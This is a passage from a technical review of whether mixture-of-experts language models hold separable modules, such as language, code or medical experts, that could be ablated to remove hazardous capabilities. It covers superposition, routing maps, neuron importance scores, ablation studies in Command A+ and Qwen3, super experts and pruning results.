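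Adding noise to the neurons helped modules form only if the noise grew with a neuron's activity. Qian and colleagues show why for a network with one hidden layer. Noise with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity, adds an expected error proportional to the sum of W²|h|^α over the outgoing connections, where W is the weight of each connection. If α = 0, this error is the usual penalty on squared weights. Rotating the neurons does not change that penalty, so mixing does not increase it. If α is 1 or 2, a strongly active neuron with strong connections adds a large error, and four modules appeared in the trained networks.

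Using the added error directly as a penalty, without the random noise, also produced modules, but the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task. This is discouraging for language models, whose training text covers a vast number of subjects.

How well the penalty works also depends on the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Qian and colleagues found that the penalty worked better with ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, than with functions that level off at high inputs, such as tanh.

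The number of dimensions in the input may matter too. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) find that specialized groups of neurons emerge to support complex behavior only when the network's input has few dimensions. A language model represents each token with thousands of numbers, so this result also gives little reason to expect such groups. They add that a population of neurons can be implicitly modular, with different functions in perpendicular subspaces (sets of directions in the space of activity) that all use the same neurons.

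### Features that are separate but rotated

A small calculation shows how functions can share every neuron and still be separable. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features, f₁ and f₂, along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the units:

- Unit 1 has activity (f₁ − f₂)/√2.
- Unit 2 has activity (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both units have linear mixed selectivity. A later layer can still recover f₁ exactly by adding the two activities and dividing by √2, or f₂ by subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2.

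If we delete unit 1 by setting its activity to zero, both calculations return (f₁ + f₂)/2, so the later layer can no longer distinguish the features. When only f₁ is present, with a value of 1, the layer computes 0.5 for both features, so the deletion has damaged both without removing either.

Deleting the direction of f₁ works much better. This means measuring how far the activity extends along that direction and subtracting that amount. The subtraction leaves f₂ along its own direction, so the later layer reads f₁ as 0 and f₂ exactly as before. The two features were mixed only because their directions didn't line up with the axes of individual units.

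Some trained networks seem to be organized this way. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks of the kind psychologists give to animals. Two of the tasks were responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They tested this pair for a double dissociation, in which ablating one part of the network harms only the first task and ablating another part harms only the second. A score of 0 means no dissociation.

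In networks with the tanh activation function, ablating groups of units gave a score of 0.00, and searching for a better grouping raised it only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues first learned a rotation of the activity and then ablated subspaces, the score was 0.37. Allowing subspaces that were not at right angles to each other raised it to 0.47. In networks with softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, ablating groups of units gave 0.59 without a learned rotation. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' finding that the activation function affects whether separate functions get separate neurons.

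Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern for content and artistic style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. In one image model, sorting the units into two groups barely separated style from content. Pictures with similar activity in the "style" group shared a style only 1.1 times as often as pictures with similar activity in the "content" group. The ratio was 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a more general linear transformation.

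This is weaker evidence than the result for recurrent networks, because it shows where the information is but not what the model would lose if someone deleted it. The method also separates only two functions at a time. To remove a subspace, a developer has to find the right transformation and then change the weights of every unit that takes part, rather than delete a block from the model's file.

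### More features than dimensions

A rotation can separate features only if the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own perpendicular direction. A layer with m units has at most m perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

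Features can share a unit when they are rarely active. One unit can store two features as f₁ − f₂, where positive activity means the first is present and negative activity means the second is. This code fails only when both are present. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, both appear in 1 of every 10,000 inputs on average.

Mixed selectivity describes how units respond and is easy to confuse with superposition, which concerns the angles between features. The two rotated features above give mixed units without superposition because their directions are perpendicular. Units can also become mixed in a layer with plenty of room for its features, because the random weights at the start of training put several features on the same unit. Nonlinear mixing is proposed to help by adding dimensions to the population's activity, and superposition by fitting more features into the available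 dimensions.

The difference matters for removal because no rotation can undo superposition. Take three features in a plane with their directions at 120 degrees to one another, an arrangement that small trained networks do produce. The activity of the two units is

- f₁ − (f₂ + f₃)/2 for unit 1, which lies along the first feature's direction, and
- (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃) for unit 2.

Setting unit 1 to zero deletes the first feature's direction. This leaves unit 2, which contains only the difference between f₂ and f₃, so these two features now point in opposite directions along one line.

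How much harm this does depends on which features occur together. Suppose a later layer reads each feature by measuring the activity along its direction and setting negative results to zero:

| Features present, each with value 1 | Readings of f₁, f₂, f₃ before | Readings after deleting direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| f₂ only | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| f₃ only | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
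| f₂ and f₃ | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The later layer can compensate for the weaker readings of 0.75 by scaling them up, but it cannot recover the last case, because f₂ and f₃ cancel and leave the same activity as an input with no features. The network loses little if the remaining features almost never appear together. But deleting a hazardous third feature could do noticeable damage if the remaining two are closely related, such as two topics in general biology.

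### Superposition in small MoE models

There is a theoretical reason to expect less superposition in MoE models than in dense ones. A neuron reserved for a rare feature wastes most of its computation in a dense network, where it runs on every token. It wastes less in an MoE model, where it runs only when the router picks its expert. Shi and colleagues trace this prediction to a 2022 report on toy models by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and say they found no direct test of it.

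*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compares superposition, the packing of several features into each dimension, in toy dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) networks. The networks compress a list of artificial features, most of which can be zero, into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. In the MoE versions, a router chooses which experts do the compressing. With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and dividing the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts progressively reduced the packing. The MoE networks, which had less superposition, reconstructed the features less accurately than the dense network, but the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

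Chaudhari and colleagues then counted how many features each expert represented cleanly, meaning with little overlap with other features. They trained 100 ten-expert models from random starting weights, and another 100 in which the router's starting weights assigned a set of features to each expert.

| Features an expert represents cleanly | Experts out of 1,000, random start | Experts out of 1,000, assigned start |
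|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 or more | 14 | 56 |

Assigning features at the start raised the share of experts with at least one clean feature from 54% to 67%, and the share with two or more from 15% to 28%. Experts cleanly represented only important features, meaning those on which training penalized errors heavily. When all features were equally important, experts put all of them in superposition. A developer who wanted a clean expert for hazardous knowledge might therefore do better to influence the router early than to hope for specialization. But each expert here had only 10 dimensions, and even the best represented only five features cleanly.

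Inputs containing a clean feature also often went to other experts. With random starting weights, an expert with one clean feature received 67% of the inputs in which that feature appeared alone, but only 18% of those in which other features were also present. With assigned features, the figures were 100% and 24%. If the expert were deleted, the other experts would still process most inputs containing the feature, and they may represent it less cleanly.

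These models have no attention layers, use synthetic data and, in this experiment, send each input to a single expert. Chaudhari and colleagues say the results may not transfer to large language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) offers some support from real language models. It reports that single neurons inside experts often identify a concept almost as well as groups of neurons do, which is less common in dense models.

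### Mixing inside and across a module's boundary

Even perfectly pure neurons would not guarantee that a developer could cut out an expert. Consider a model with two experts of two neurons each, and four features: viruses (V), bacteria (B), Python (P) and Java (J). There are several ways to arrange them:

| Arrangement | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Effect of deleting expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed neurons, one subject per expert | V + B, V − B | P + J, P − J | Removes biology, leaves programming intact |
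| Pure neurons, both subjects in each expert | V, P | B, J | Removes viruses and Python, leaves bacteria and Java |
| Mixed neurons, both subjects in each expert | V + P, B + J | V − P, B − J | Damages all four, removes none completely |

An auditor who recorded only single neurons would prefer the second arrangement, where every neuron is pure, but a developer who wants to remove biology should prefer the first, even though every neuron in it is mixed. Mixing interferes with removing a whole module only when it crosses the module's boundary. Neurons inside the boundary can combine the module's features in any proportions, even in superposition, because they are all removed together.

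Dorrell and colleagues' theory predicts whether two variables get separate neurons, but not whether those neurons sit in the same expert. The toy MoE results come closer to answering that question because they concern whole experts.

But mixing inside a module is harmless only if the developer wants to remove everything the module contains. In the first arrangement, deleting expert 1 to get rid of viruses also removes bacteria. Deleting one of its neurons would leave V + B or V − B, the same problem as with the two rotated features. Real experts contain many more features, so a narrow capability such as working with dangerous viruses will often be only part of what an expert contains. The developer then has to remove part of the expert, so mixing and superposition matter again.

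Neuron recordings are therefore not enough to decide whether an expert can be removed. They can help show what the expert contains, if the auditor tests enough subjects and looks at the neurons together. The auditor also needs to know whether other experts contain the same capability, as they may in the toy models, and whether the rest of the network depends on this expert's output. Recordings can mislead about that dependence, as the sound signals in the rats' parietal cortex did, so in a language model the auditor has to test for it by switching the expert off.

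## Maps of what experts and neurons respond to in trained language models

An auditor who wants to switch off experts must first choose which ones. The usual way is to map the experts by running the model on many texts, recording which experts the router picks for each token, and looking for experts that process one kind of text more than others. Some researchers find experts that are used more for certain subjects or languages, while others find that the router picks experts mostly by the token itself, whatever the text is about.

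If an expert responds to biology, deleting it might remove some of the model's knowledge of biology. If it instead responds to the token "cell", it also processes texts about prisons, batteries and spreadsheets, so deleting it would impair the model on all of these subjects and leave most of its knowledge of biology in other experts.

### Tokens or subjects

The case that experts specialize by token goes back to *OpenMoE* (2024), which describes an early family of open MoE models. Their experts showed no significant specialization by programming language, even for rare languages such as Assembly and BlitzMax. But each of the individual tokens it examined went to only a few fixed experts. *OpenMoE* calls this "context-independent specialization" because the router seemed to ignore the surrounding text. The evidence was already mixed, since the experts did specialize fairly clearly by natural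 language and for mathematics.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives a more general reason to distrust subject labels. The router's scores for a token with vector x are Wx, so the scores of two tokens differ by W(x − x′), and tokens with similar vectors tend to go to the same experts. A subject therefore affects routing only if it affects the tokens' vectors. The paper accepts that experts specialize, since they would otherwise be redundant, but concludes that distances between vectors need not match human categories unless developers train for that explicitly.

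On the other side, *The Expert Strikes Back* lists studies that find experts for broad subjects such as biology or code, including *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced an open model with 64 experts per layer. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because a router may send biology text to some experts twice as often as it sends them other text, yet still send most biology text to other experts.

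### Experts that prefer languages

The clearest broad preferences are for particular languages. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran four MoE models on the same passages in English and 12 other languages. For each passage, they averaged the router's weights to get each expert's share, then compared these shares with those for the English version. Their score is 0 if the shares are identical and rises toward 1 as they diverge. Because the translations mean the same thing, differences in routing come from the language, not the subject.

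Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. Models had higher reading-comprehension accuracy in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between accuracy and divergence from English routing was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

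Two later studies found the same pattern across layers. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) shows it for pairs of English, Chinese and Arabic. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) largely confirms it with a different measure, which counts the experts that run and ignores the size of their weights.

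Subject matter had a weaker effect, and in different layers, with medical and mathematical texts diverging from general English mostly in the middle of the network. Bandarkar and colleagues then looked for individual experts that specialized in a language or subject. They counted an expert as specialized if its share of tokens was at least 30 percentage points higher on text in that language or subject than on general English. For example, an expert that processes 5% of general tokens would have to process at least 35% of mathematical ones. No expert in any of the four models met this standard for both a foreign language and either mathematics or medicine.

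The strict threshold weakens this result, which they call a very convincing display of modularity. Only nine experts in the 16 middle layers of gpt-oss-20b met the threshold for mathematics, and two short lists can easily have no experts in common. An expert with a mild preference for both Chinese and mathematics would appear on neither list.

### Labels for single experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* takes a third position, that experts perform narrow tasks. For each expert, a language model wrote a one-sentence label after reading the 20 passages where the expert contributed most to the layer's output and the words the expert promoted. A second model used the label to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where it was not. Most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means no mistakes.

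One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completed chemical words after endings such as "-amine". A third responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. A few had specialties closer to subjects, such as an expert that worked mostly on legal and patent documents.

To check this without human labels, the study grouped the model's vocabulary at different levels of detail, from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the score was much higher for narrow groups. Part of that gap comes from the measure itself, because merging narrow groups into broad ones can lower such a score but cannot raise it. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that late experts pick out something more specific than a broad subject.

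It is less clear whether one label can describe an expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) identifies the token features that predict when the router will choose a given expert, and groups them by similarity. An expert that handled only one subject would have a single cluster of features. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in the OLMoE layer tested and 11.3 in the gpt-oss-20b layer. The features of one expert were more closely related than those in an arbitrary collection, but they still covered many separate topics.

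These results are probably compatible, because the labels describe each expert when it is most active. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so an average expert processes 125,000 of every million tokens, and 20 passages provide little evidence about most of those tokens.

### Looking at the neurons inside experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, mapped the neurons inside the experts of six models: three generations of Qwen models with about 30 to 35 billion parameters, the smaller Qwen1.5-MoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and OLMoE. They used nine groups of text, which they call domains. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of open-ended text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only open-ended text.

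They gave each neuron an importance score for each domain:

importance = √(Σ [p(t) × a(t)]²) × ‖w‖

The sum runs over all tokens t in the domain's texts. For each token, p(t) is the router's weight on the neuron's expert, which is zero if the expert does not run, and a(t) is the neuron's activity. The last factor, ‖w‖, is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output per unit of activity.

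Suppose two neurons both have ‖w‖ = 1. The first has activity 2 on 100 tokens, with a router weight of 0.5, so it scores √(100 × 1²) = 10. The second has activity 4 on 400 tokens, with a router weight of 0.1, so it scores √(400 × 0.4²) = 8. The second neuron is more active and on more tokens, but it ranks lower because its router weight is lower.

For each domain, Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer, which is 6,144 of the 98,304 in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 6.25%. Sets from different texts in the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%, depending on the model, and sets from different domains by 15% to 24%. The gap remained when they selected the top 1%, 3.125% or 12.5%.

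This might simply mean that domains use different words. To test that, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in all the text samples. Only 6 to 11 kinds of token qualified, probably mostly punctuation and digits, since they had to appear in Chinese, English and code. The overlap between domains rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), so token identity explains part of what domains share. But 74% to 91% of the gap remained, so the same token depends on different neurons in different contexts, which a purely token-based account does not predict.

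The router's choice of expert doesn't fully explain the gap either. If every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for all domains, the sets for different domains would overlap by 29% to 49%, but the actual overlap was about half that. Domains that share an expert therefore tend to rely on different neurons inside it, somewhat as in the earlier example, where each expert has one neuron for biology and another for programming.

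### Experts that lean toward a domain

Most of the top neurons are still mixed. Only 28% to 40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it, meaning they were not in the top set for any of the other eight domains. This share depends heavily on how the domains are chosen. A neuron important for both kinds of medical text does not count as exclusive, although it may be purely medical. Adding more domains could only reduce the exclusive share.

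Zhou and colleagues used the exclusive neurons to find experts that specialize in a domain. If medicine accounts for 10% of all the exclusive neurons in a layer but 40% of those in one expert, that expert has four times the expected share of medicine neurons. They call an expert "enriched" for a domain if its share exceeds the expected share by more than chance would explain. They then compared each domain's enriched experts with the experts the router chose on new text.

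| Model | Experts enriched for a domain | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons in them | Share of the domain's routing they receive | Share of other domains' routing they receive | Correlation of enrichment with routing preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 40% | 14% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 31% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 32% | 11% | 0.57 |
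| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 36% | 16% | 0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 27% | 23% | 0.37 |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 30% | 17% | 0.64 |

So 13% to 23% of experts hold 66% to 83% of a domain's exclusive neurons, and the router prefers to send that domain to them. (The paper's introduction gives correlations of 0.42 to 0.71, which match a version of the score without the router's weights.)

The correlations partly follow from the method, because a neuron's importance grows with the number of tokens its expert receives from a domain. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38 but remained positive in all six models.

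These results show how both sides of the dispute can be right. Some experts receive two or three times as large a share of one domain's routing as of the others'. But there are no clear boundaries, because those experts also process other domains, and most of the routing for their main domain goes to other experts. The pattern also depends on the model, since experts in Qwen1.5-MoE show hardly any preference.

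### What a subject label tells an auditor

Suppose an auditor of Qwen3-30B-A3B labels the experts enriched for medicine "medical experts" and proposes deleting them. If medicine is typical of the nine domains, these experts handle 40% of medical routing and 14% of the routing for everything else. Deleting them would affect a good deal of other text and leave in place the experts that handle the other 60% of medical routing. The label is accurate about what these experts prefer, but it greatly overstates how well they isolate medicine.

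The neurons an auditor identifies also depend on the kind of text used. In five of the six models, the top neurons for medical multiple-choice questions overlapped by 41% to 52% with those for open-ended medical text. An auditor who used multiple-choice questions, such as those in WMDP, to find the important neurons could therefore miss about half of those that matter when the model writes an explanation. Some of that mismatch is variation between samples, since the top neurons for two samples of the same kind of text don't overlap completely either.

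A better audit would report how much of a subject's text each expert receives, what else the expert processes, and how both change with the format of the text. It would also need text about the hazard itself. None of the nine groups covers hazardous biology, and an expert that receives a disproportionate share of medical text may or may not do the same for text about hazardous biology.

### How maps change during training

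Routing settles fairly early in training, which may help an auditor who wants to map a model early and use the same map later. *OLMoE* compares the router's choices at intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) with its choices at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. After 40% of pretraining, up to about 80% of the choices matched the final ones, compared with 12.5% for random routing.

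But the importance of individual neurons changes more during training than the importance of experts. Zhou and colleagues ranked both at successive checkpoints. In OLMoE, the median correlation between consecutive rankings was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. In OpenMoE, it was 0.92 and 0.84. Neuron rankings sometimes changed even when routing barely did. Using one set of texts, the team picked 240 cases in OLMoE where at most 5% of the routing load shifted between experts but the neuron ranking changed noticeably. On new text, 209 of them met the same criteria.

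OLMoE's experts are stable only over short stretches of pretraining. Between the first and last pretraining checkpoints, the average correlation was 0.43 for the experts and 0.34 for the neurons, so both kinds of map go out of date over a whole run.

The neurons serving each domain kept changing during pretraining, but the degree of specialization changed much less. At the earliest OLMoE checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, neuron sets overlapped by 71% within domains and 21% across them. The gap stayed at 48 to 50 percentage points for the rest of pretraining.

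Most of the change after pretraining came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The neuron correlation across that step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open MoE model, and it was above 0.99 for the later steps. A map made after supervised fine-tuning should therefore remain usable through the later steps, but an earlier map needs rechecking.

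### Pruning neurons across experts

Zhou and colleagues also used their scores to shrink the models. They deleted the neurons with the lowest importance, regardless of which expert they were in, so some experts lost most of their neurons and others almost none. The main version of the method adds up a neuron's scores over all domains. With a quarter of the neurons gone, the six models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. With half gone, four models kept 83% to 88%, while GLM-4.7-Flash kept 66% and Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 61%.

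This allows a direct check of how well expert boundaries match the neurons worth keeping. If a developer can keep only whole experts and chooses the half of them with the most neurons on the list to keep, that half covers 76% to 89% of the list. A second version of the method, which keeps neurons that matter a lot to any one domain, gives 68% to 83%. Keeping whole experts is a fair approximation, but it leaves out 11% to 32% of the chosen neurons.

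Pruning neurons worked better than pruning experts in some comparisons but not others. Zhou and colleagues compared their neuron-pruning method with REAP, which deletes whole experts. On GLM-4.7-Flash with a quarter removed, the second version of their method averaged 71.9% on 11 tasks, against 69.0% for REAP, but the two were practically equal on 13 tasks when each score was measured relative to the original model's. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with half removed, REAP kept 77% of performance and the main neuron method kept 61%.

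The Qwen3 result is more relevant to capability removal than the averages suggest, because pruning damaged some capabilities far more than others. Neuron pruning cut the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 87.2% to 0.6%, although it was not meant to remove programming. The MMLU score fell only from 79.5% to 73.3%, and the model still solved 68% of a set of harder mathematics problems, down from 96%. REAP instead preserved the HumanEval score, at 87.8%, but reduced accuracy on a Chinese exam from 83.4% to 46.4%.

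The text used to score the neurons strongly affected which abilities survived pruning. When Zhou and colleagues scored the neurons on open-ended text alone, the pruned Qwen3 reached 63.4% on HumanEval and did worse on multiple-choice questions. A developer could perhaps remove a hazardous subject by leaving it out of the scoring text. But the programming loss occurred even though the scoring text included code, so the method can't yet control precisely what a model loses.

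### Active neurons that the model may not need

A model may not need every part that a map shows as active. The importance score measures how large a neuron's contributions are but ignores their direction. If one neuron adds a large vector to the layer's output and another subtracts the same vector whenever it does, both get high scores, but deleting the pair changes nothing. Other parts of the network may also be able to replace an active expert. This may explain why removing the code experts in Command A+ did not measurably reduce the model's programming score.

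Bandarkar and colleagues found that an expert's preference can be a misleading guide to the effect of suppressing it. They could suppress a significant number of the experts that favored non-English text in the middle layers without a major loss of performance, but suppressing such experts in the early and late layers caused a large drop. For experts that favored mathematics or medicine, the harm came from suppressing those in the middle layers instead. Language preferences were also weaker in the middle layers, which hinted at where the damage would be smaller, but no one could have predicted the amount of damage from the map of preferences.

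*The Expert Strikes Back* measures both when experts are active and whether they push the model toward the words their labels predict. For 30 OLMoE experts, the labeled expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. On text written for other experts, the router left it idle 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels describe real contributions, but a model may still produce the right word without its largest contributor. The paper recommends treating labels as tentative and checking them with ablations.

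Zhou and colleagues checked their neuron sets this way by setting the top 10% of neurons for one domain to zero and testing the model on tasks from that domain. No model scored above 0.4% on either of two programming tests without its top code neurons. No model scored above 1.1% on a set of school-level problems after losing its top neurons for either kind of mathematical text. Deleting a random 10% of neurons lowered the score on any task by at most 16 percentage points, so the choice of neurons mattered far more than the number.

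The models clearly depend on these neurons, at least as a group. But most of a domain's top neurons are also important to other domains, and each ablated model was tested only on the domain whose neurons were removed. If a model scores near zero on a programming test after losing its top code neurons, it may have lost only the ability to program, or it may have lost the ability to write anything coherent.

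## Tests that switch groups of experts off

To find out whether an ablation was specific, researchers have to test the ablated model on capabilities it should have kept. Salomone and colleagues did this for six groups of experts in Command A+ and found that the ablation was clearly specific for only one.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

The study went as follows:

1. Salomone and colleagues ran labeled texts through the model and recorded how much of the routing each expert received.
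2. For each of six subjects (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they listed the 16 experts with the strongest preference for it, leaving out the shared expert. They call each list a family.
3. They fixed the families and their supposed roles before switching anything off, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.
4. They masked one family at a time in the router, at every MoE layer, and measured how much worse the model became on each subject.
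5. They did the same with about ten random sets of 16 experts.

Most of the damage was measured in nats. A rise of 1 nat in loss means the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability on average.

A family had to meet two conditions to count as a module. The damage to its own subject had to exceed the average damage from random sets by more than two standard deviations, and the worst side effect on another subject could be at most a third of the intended damage.

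Masking the Arabic family raised the error on Arabic by 1.80 nats, well above the random threshold of 0.64. The largest side effect was a rise of 0.43 on English, which is less than a third of 1.80 (0.60), so the family passes. Masking the code family raised the error on code by 0.49 nats. The error on mathematics rose by 0.17, which is more than a third of 0.49 (about 0.16), so the family fails.

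| Family | Intended damage | Threshold from random sets | A third of the damage | Worst side effect | Passes on the measured values | Passes with error margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, by 0.002 | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
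| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, by 0.009 | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | No | No |

Three of the six families pass when judged by the measured values alone. Salomone and colleagues also applied a stricter rule that allows for sampling error by using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the intended damage and the upper end of the interval for the side effect. Only Arabic passes this version. For mathematics, the lower end for the intended damage is 0.33, so the upper end for the side effect would have to be below 0.11, and it isn't.

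For five of the six families, switching off the experts did more damage to the family's own subject than switching off random experts did. The router's preference for certain experts on a subject was therefore a fairly good sign that they mattered for that subject, but a poor sign that they mattered only for it.

Deleting even the Arabic family would noticeably harm the model's English. A rise of 0.43 nats means the model gives the correct English token about a third less probability. Some of this damage probably comes from losing any eighth of the experts, since switching off random sets also did damage, and the rule does not subtract that effect. The table also covers side effects only on related subjects, because the study compared languages with other languages, and mathematics with code and general reasoning. The Arabic result therefore does not show how much the model's mathematics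 or programming suffered.

The way Salomone and colleagues built the families may also have hidden some modularity. They identify experts by number alone (the Spanish and Arabic families share experts 30 and 86) and mask them at every layer, so a family seems to be the same 16 numbers throughout the model. But nothing in training connects expert 30 in one layer with expert 30 in the next. A family chosen separately for each layer might be more specific.

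### Verdicts that change with the measurement

The Spanish family passed clearly on one collection of translated passages. On Wikipedia articles, switching it off damaged Arabic so much that the family passed by only 0.002 nats. The main experiments used a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers. When Salomone and colleagues repeated them at full precision, the Spanish family failed by 0.015 nats. The Arabic result hardly changed, at 1.81 nats.

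Whether the mathematics family passes depends on how the model is tested. It passes on the measured values when the test measures how much probability the model gives to correct solutions. When the model has to solve problems itself, masking the family lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so the side effect is about two thirds of the intended damage. Salomone and colleagues suggest that mathematics and general reasoning share experts, which only shows up when a test requires reasoning. That is plausible, but the mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop amounts to four problems.

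The format of the test can also affect the result. Zhou and colleagues switched off neurons that were important for Chinese and tested the models on two Chinese multiple-choice exams. In three models, scores were 27% to 47% after switching off neurons selected on multiple-choice questions, and 46% to 77% after switching off neurons selected on open-ended Chinese text. The first set probably also supported the skill of answering multiple-choice questions. An auditor who uses WMDP, which is also multiple-choice, both to find and to confirm "hazardous biology" neurons could mistake that skill for knowledge of hazardous biology.

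Salomone and colleagues checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They measured the overlap between two lists of preferred experts as the share of all experts on either list that appear on both. In Qwen3, the overlap was 0.60 between languages and 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+, it was 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between languages and capabilities. The method can therefore detect separate groups in the routing, but this does not show that the ablation rule would recognize a real module. The study also had no negative control to show that the rule would reject a false one.

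The study covers one main model and no safety-related family. Arabic is an unusually favorable case because a router can recognize its script and vocabulary from the tokens alone. Hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary and reasoning with ordinary biology, so I expect its experts to behave more like those for mathematics or code.

### Random controls and experts that everything needs

Switching off random experts for comparison shows whether it matters which experts someone removes. Some experts matter for nearly every subject, so the comparison does not show that the chosen experts serve only one.

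Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that every model they examined had a few experts whose removal severely reduced its performance. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and removing three of them lowered its average score on nine tasks from 70.2% to 55.0%. Removing random experts instead gave an average of 70.4%, or 70.2% when they came from the same layers as the three. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of more than 15,000 experts reduced the score on a mathematics competition from 79% to zero.

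These "super experts" sit in early layers and produce a few extremely large values, which persist through most of the later layers. Attention depends on those values to focus on certain tokens and stops working properly without them. The experts are part of the model's basic machinery, and researchers find the same ones whatever text they use in the search.

An auditor could still mistake the three experts for a mathematics module, depending on which other tasks the audit includes. Removing them from Qwen3 lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 47.2 percentage points, so the one-third rule allows losses of up to 15.7 points on other tasks. On five of the other eight tasks, the loss was between 3 and 9 points, so the experts would have passed if the auditor had tested only those five. They fail because scores also fell by 22 points on MMLU, 20 points on HellaSwag (a test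 of common sense) and 18 points on BoolQ (a set of yes/no questions).

Super experts can also distort the comparison with random sets. If someone repeated the Command A+ design on Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, about a third of the random sets would include at least one of the three super experts. With only ten sets, one or two of these could greatly raise the threshold. An auditor should therefore find the super experts first and keep them out of both the families and the random sets.

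A random set should also process about as many of the test tokens as the family does. Experts that activate more often on Arabic than on other languages process more Arabic tokens than random experts do, so removing them disrupts more of the computation on Arabic text, even if they contribute nothing specific to Arabic. A fairer comparison would use other experts that process an equal share of Arabic tokens but activate just as often on other languages.

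### Whether routing statistics predict damage

Auditors cannot test every group of experts, so they need a way to choose which ones to test. Engmann and colleagues tested four measures that researchers use to decide which experts to prune: how often the router picks an expert, the average size of the expert's output, its average weight when active, and how much its activity varies.

They applied each measure at five layers of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for 60 combinations of measure, layer and model. For each combination, they took 200 positions in Wikipedia text and ranked the experts active at each position by the measure. They set the top-ranked expert's output to zero, recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token, and then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If the measure predicts importance, removing the top-ranked expert should worsen the prediction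 more.

None of the 60 combinations passed the statistical tests. The average difference in harm never exceeded 0.23 standard deviations. Ranking the experts by the router's weight on that token did slightly better, with a difference of 0.231 in the last layer of OLMoE.

Engmann and colleagues take the difference of 0.231 as evidence that the experiment could detect a real effect. The evidence is weak because the largest of the other 60 differences was 0.222. They dismissed that one because a second, rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.036. The same test gave 0.019 for the difference of 0.231, which is also above the threshold of 0.01 that applied to it.

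Their data may also contain a weak relationship. For the size of an expert's output, 14 of the 15 differences are in the expected direction, and the average difference is about 0.06 standard deviations. A relationship that weak would hardly help predict the effect of removing a particular expert at a particular token.

But weak tendencies can add up over many tokens, and pruning results suggest that they do. REAP, the pruning method that Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced, gives each expert the score

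S = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output),

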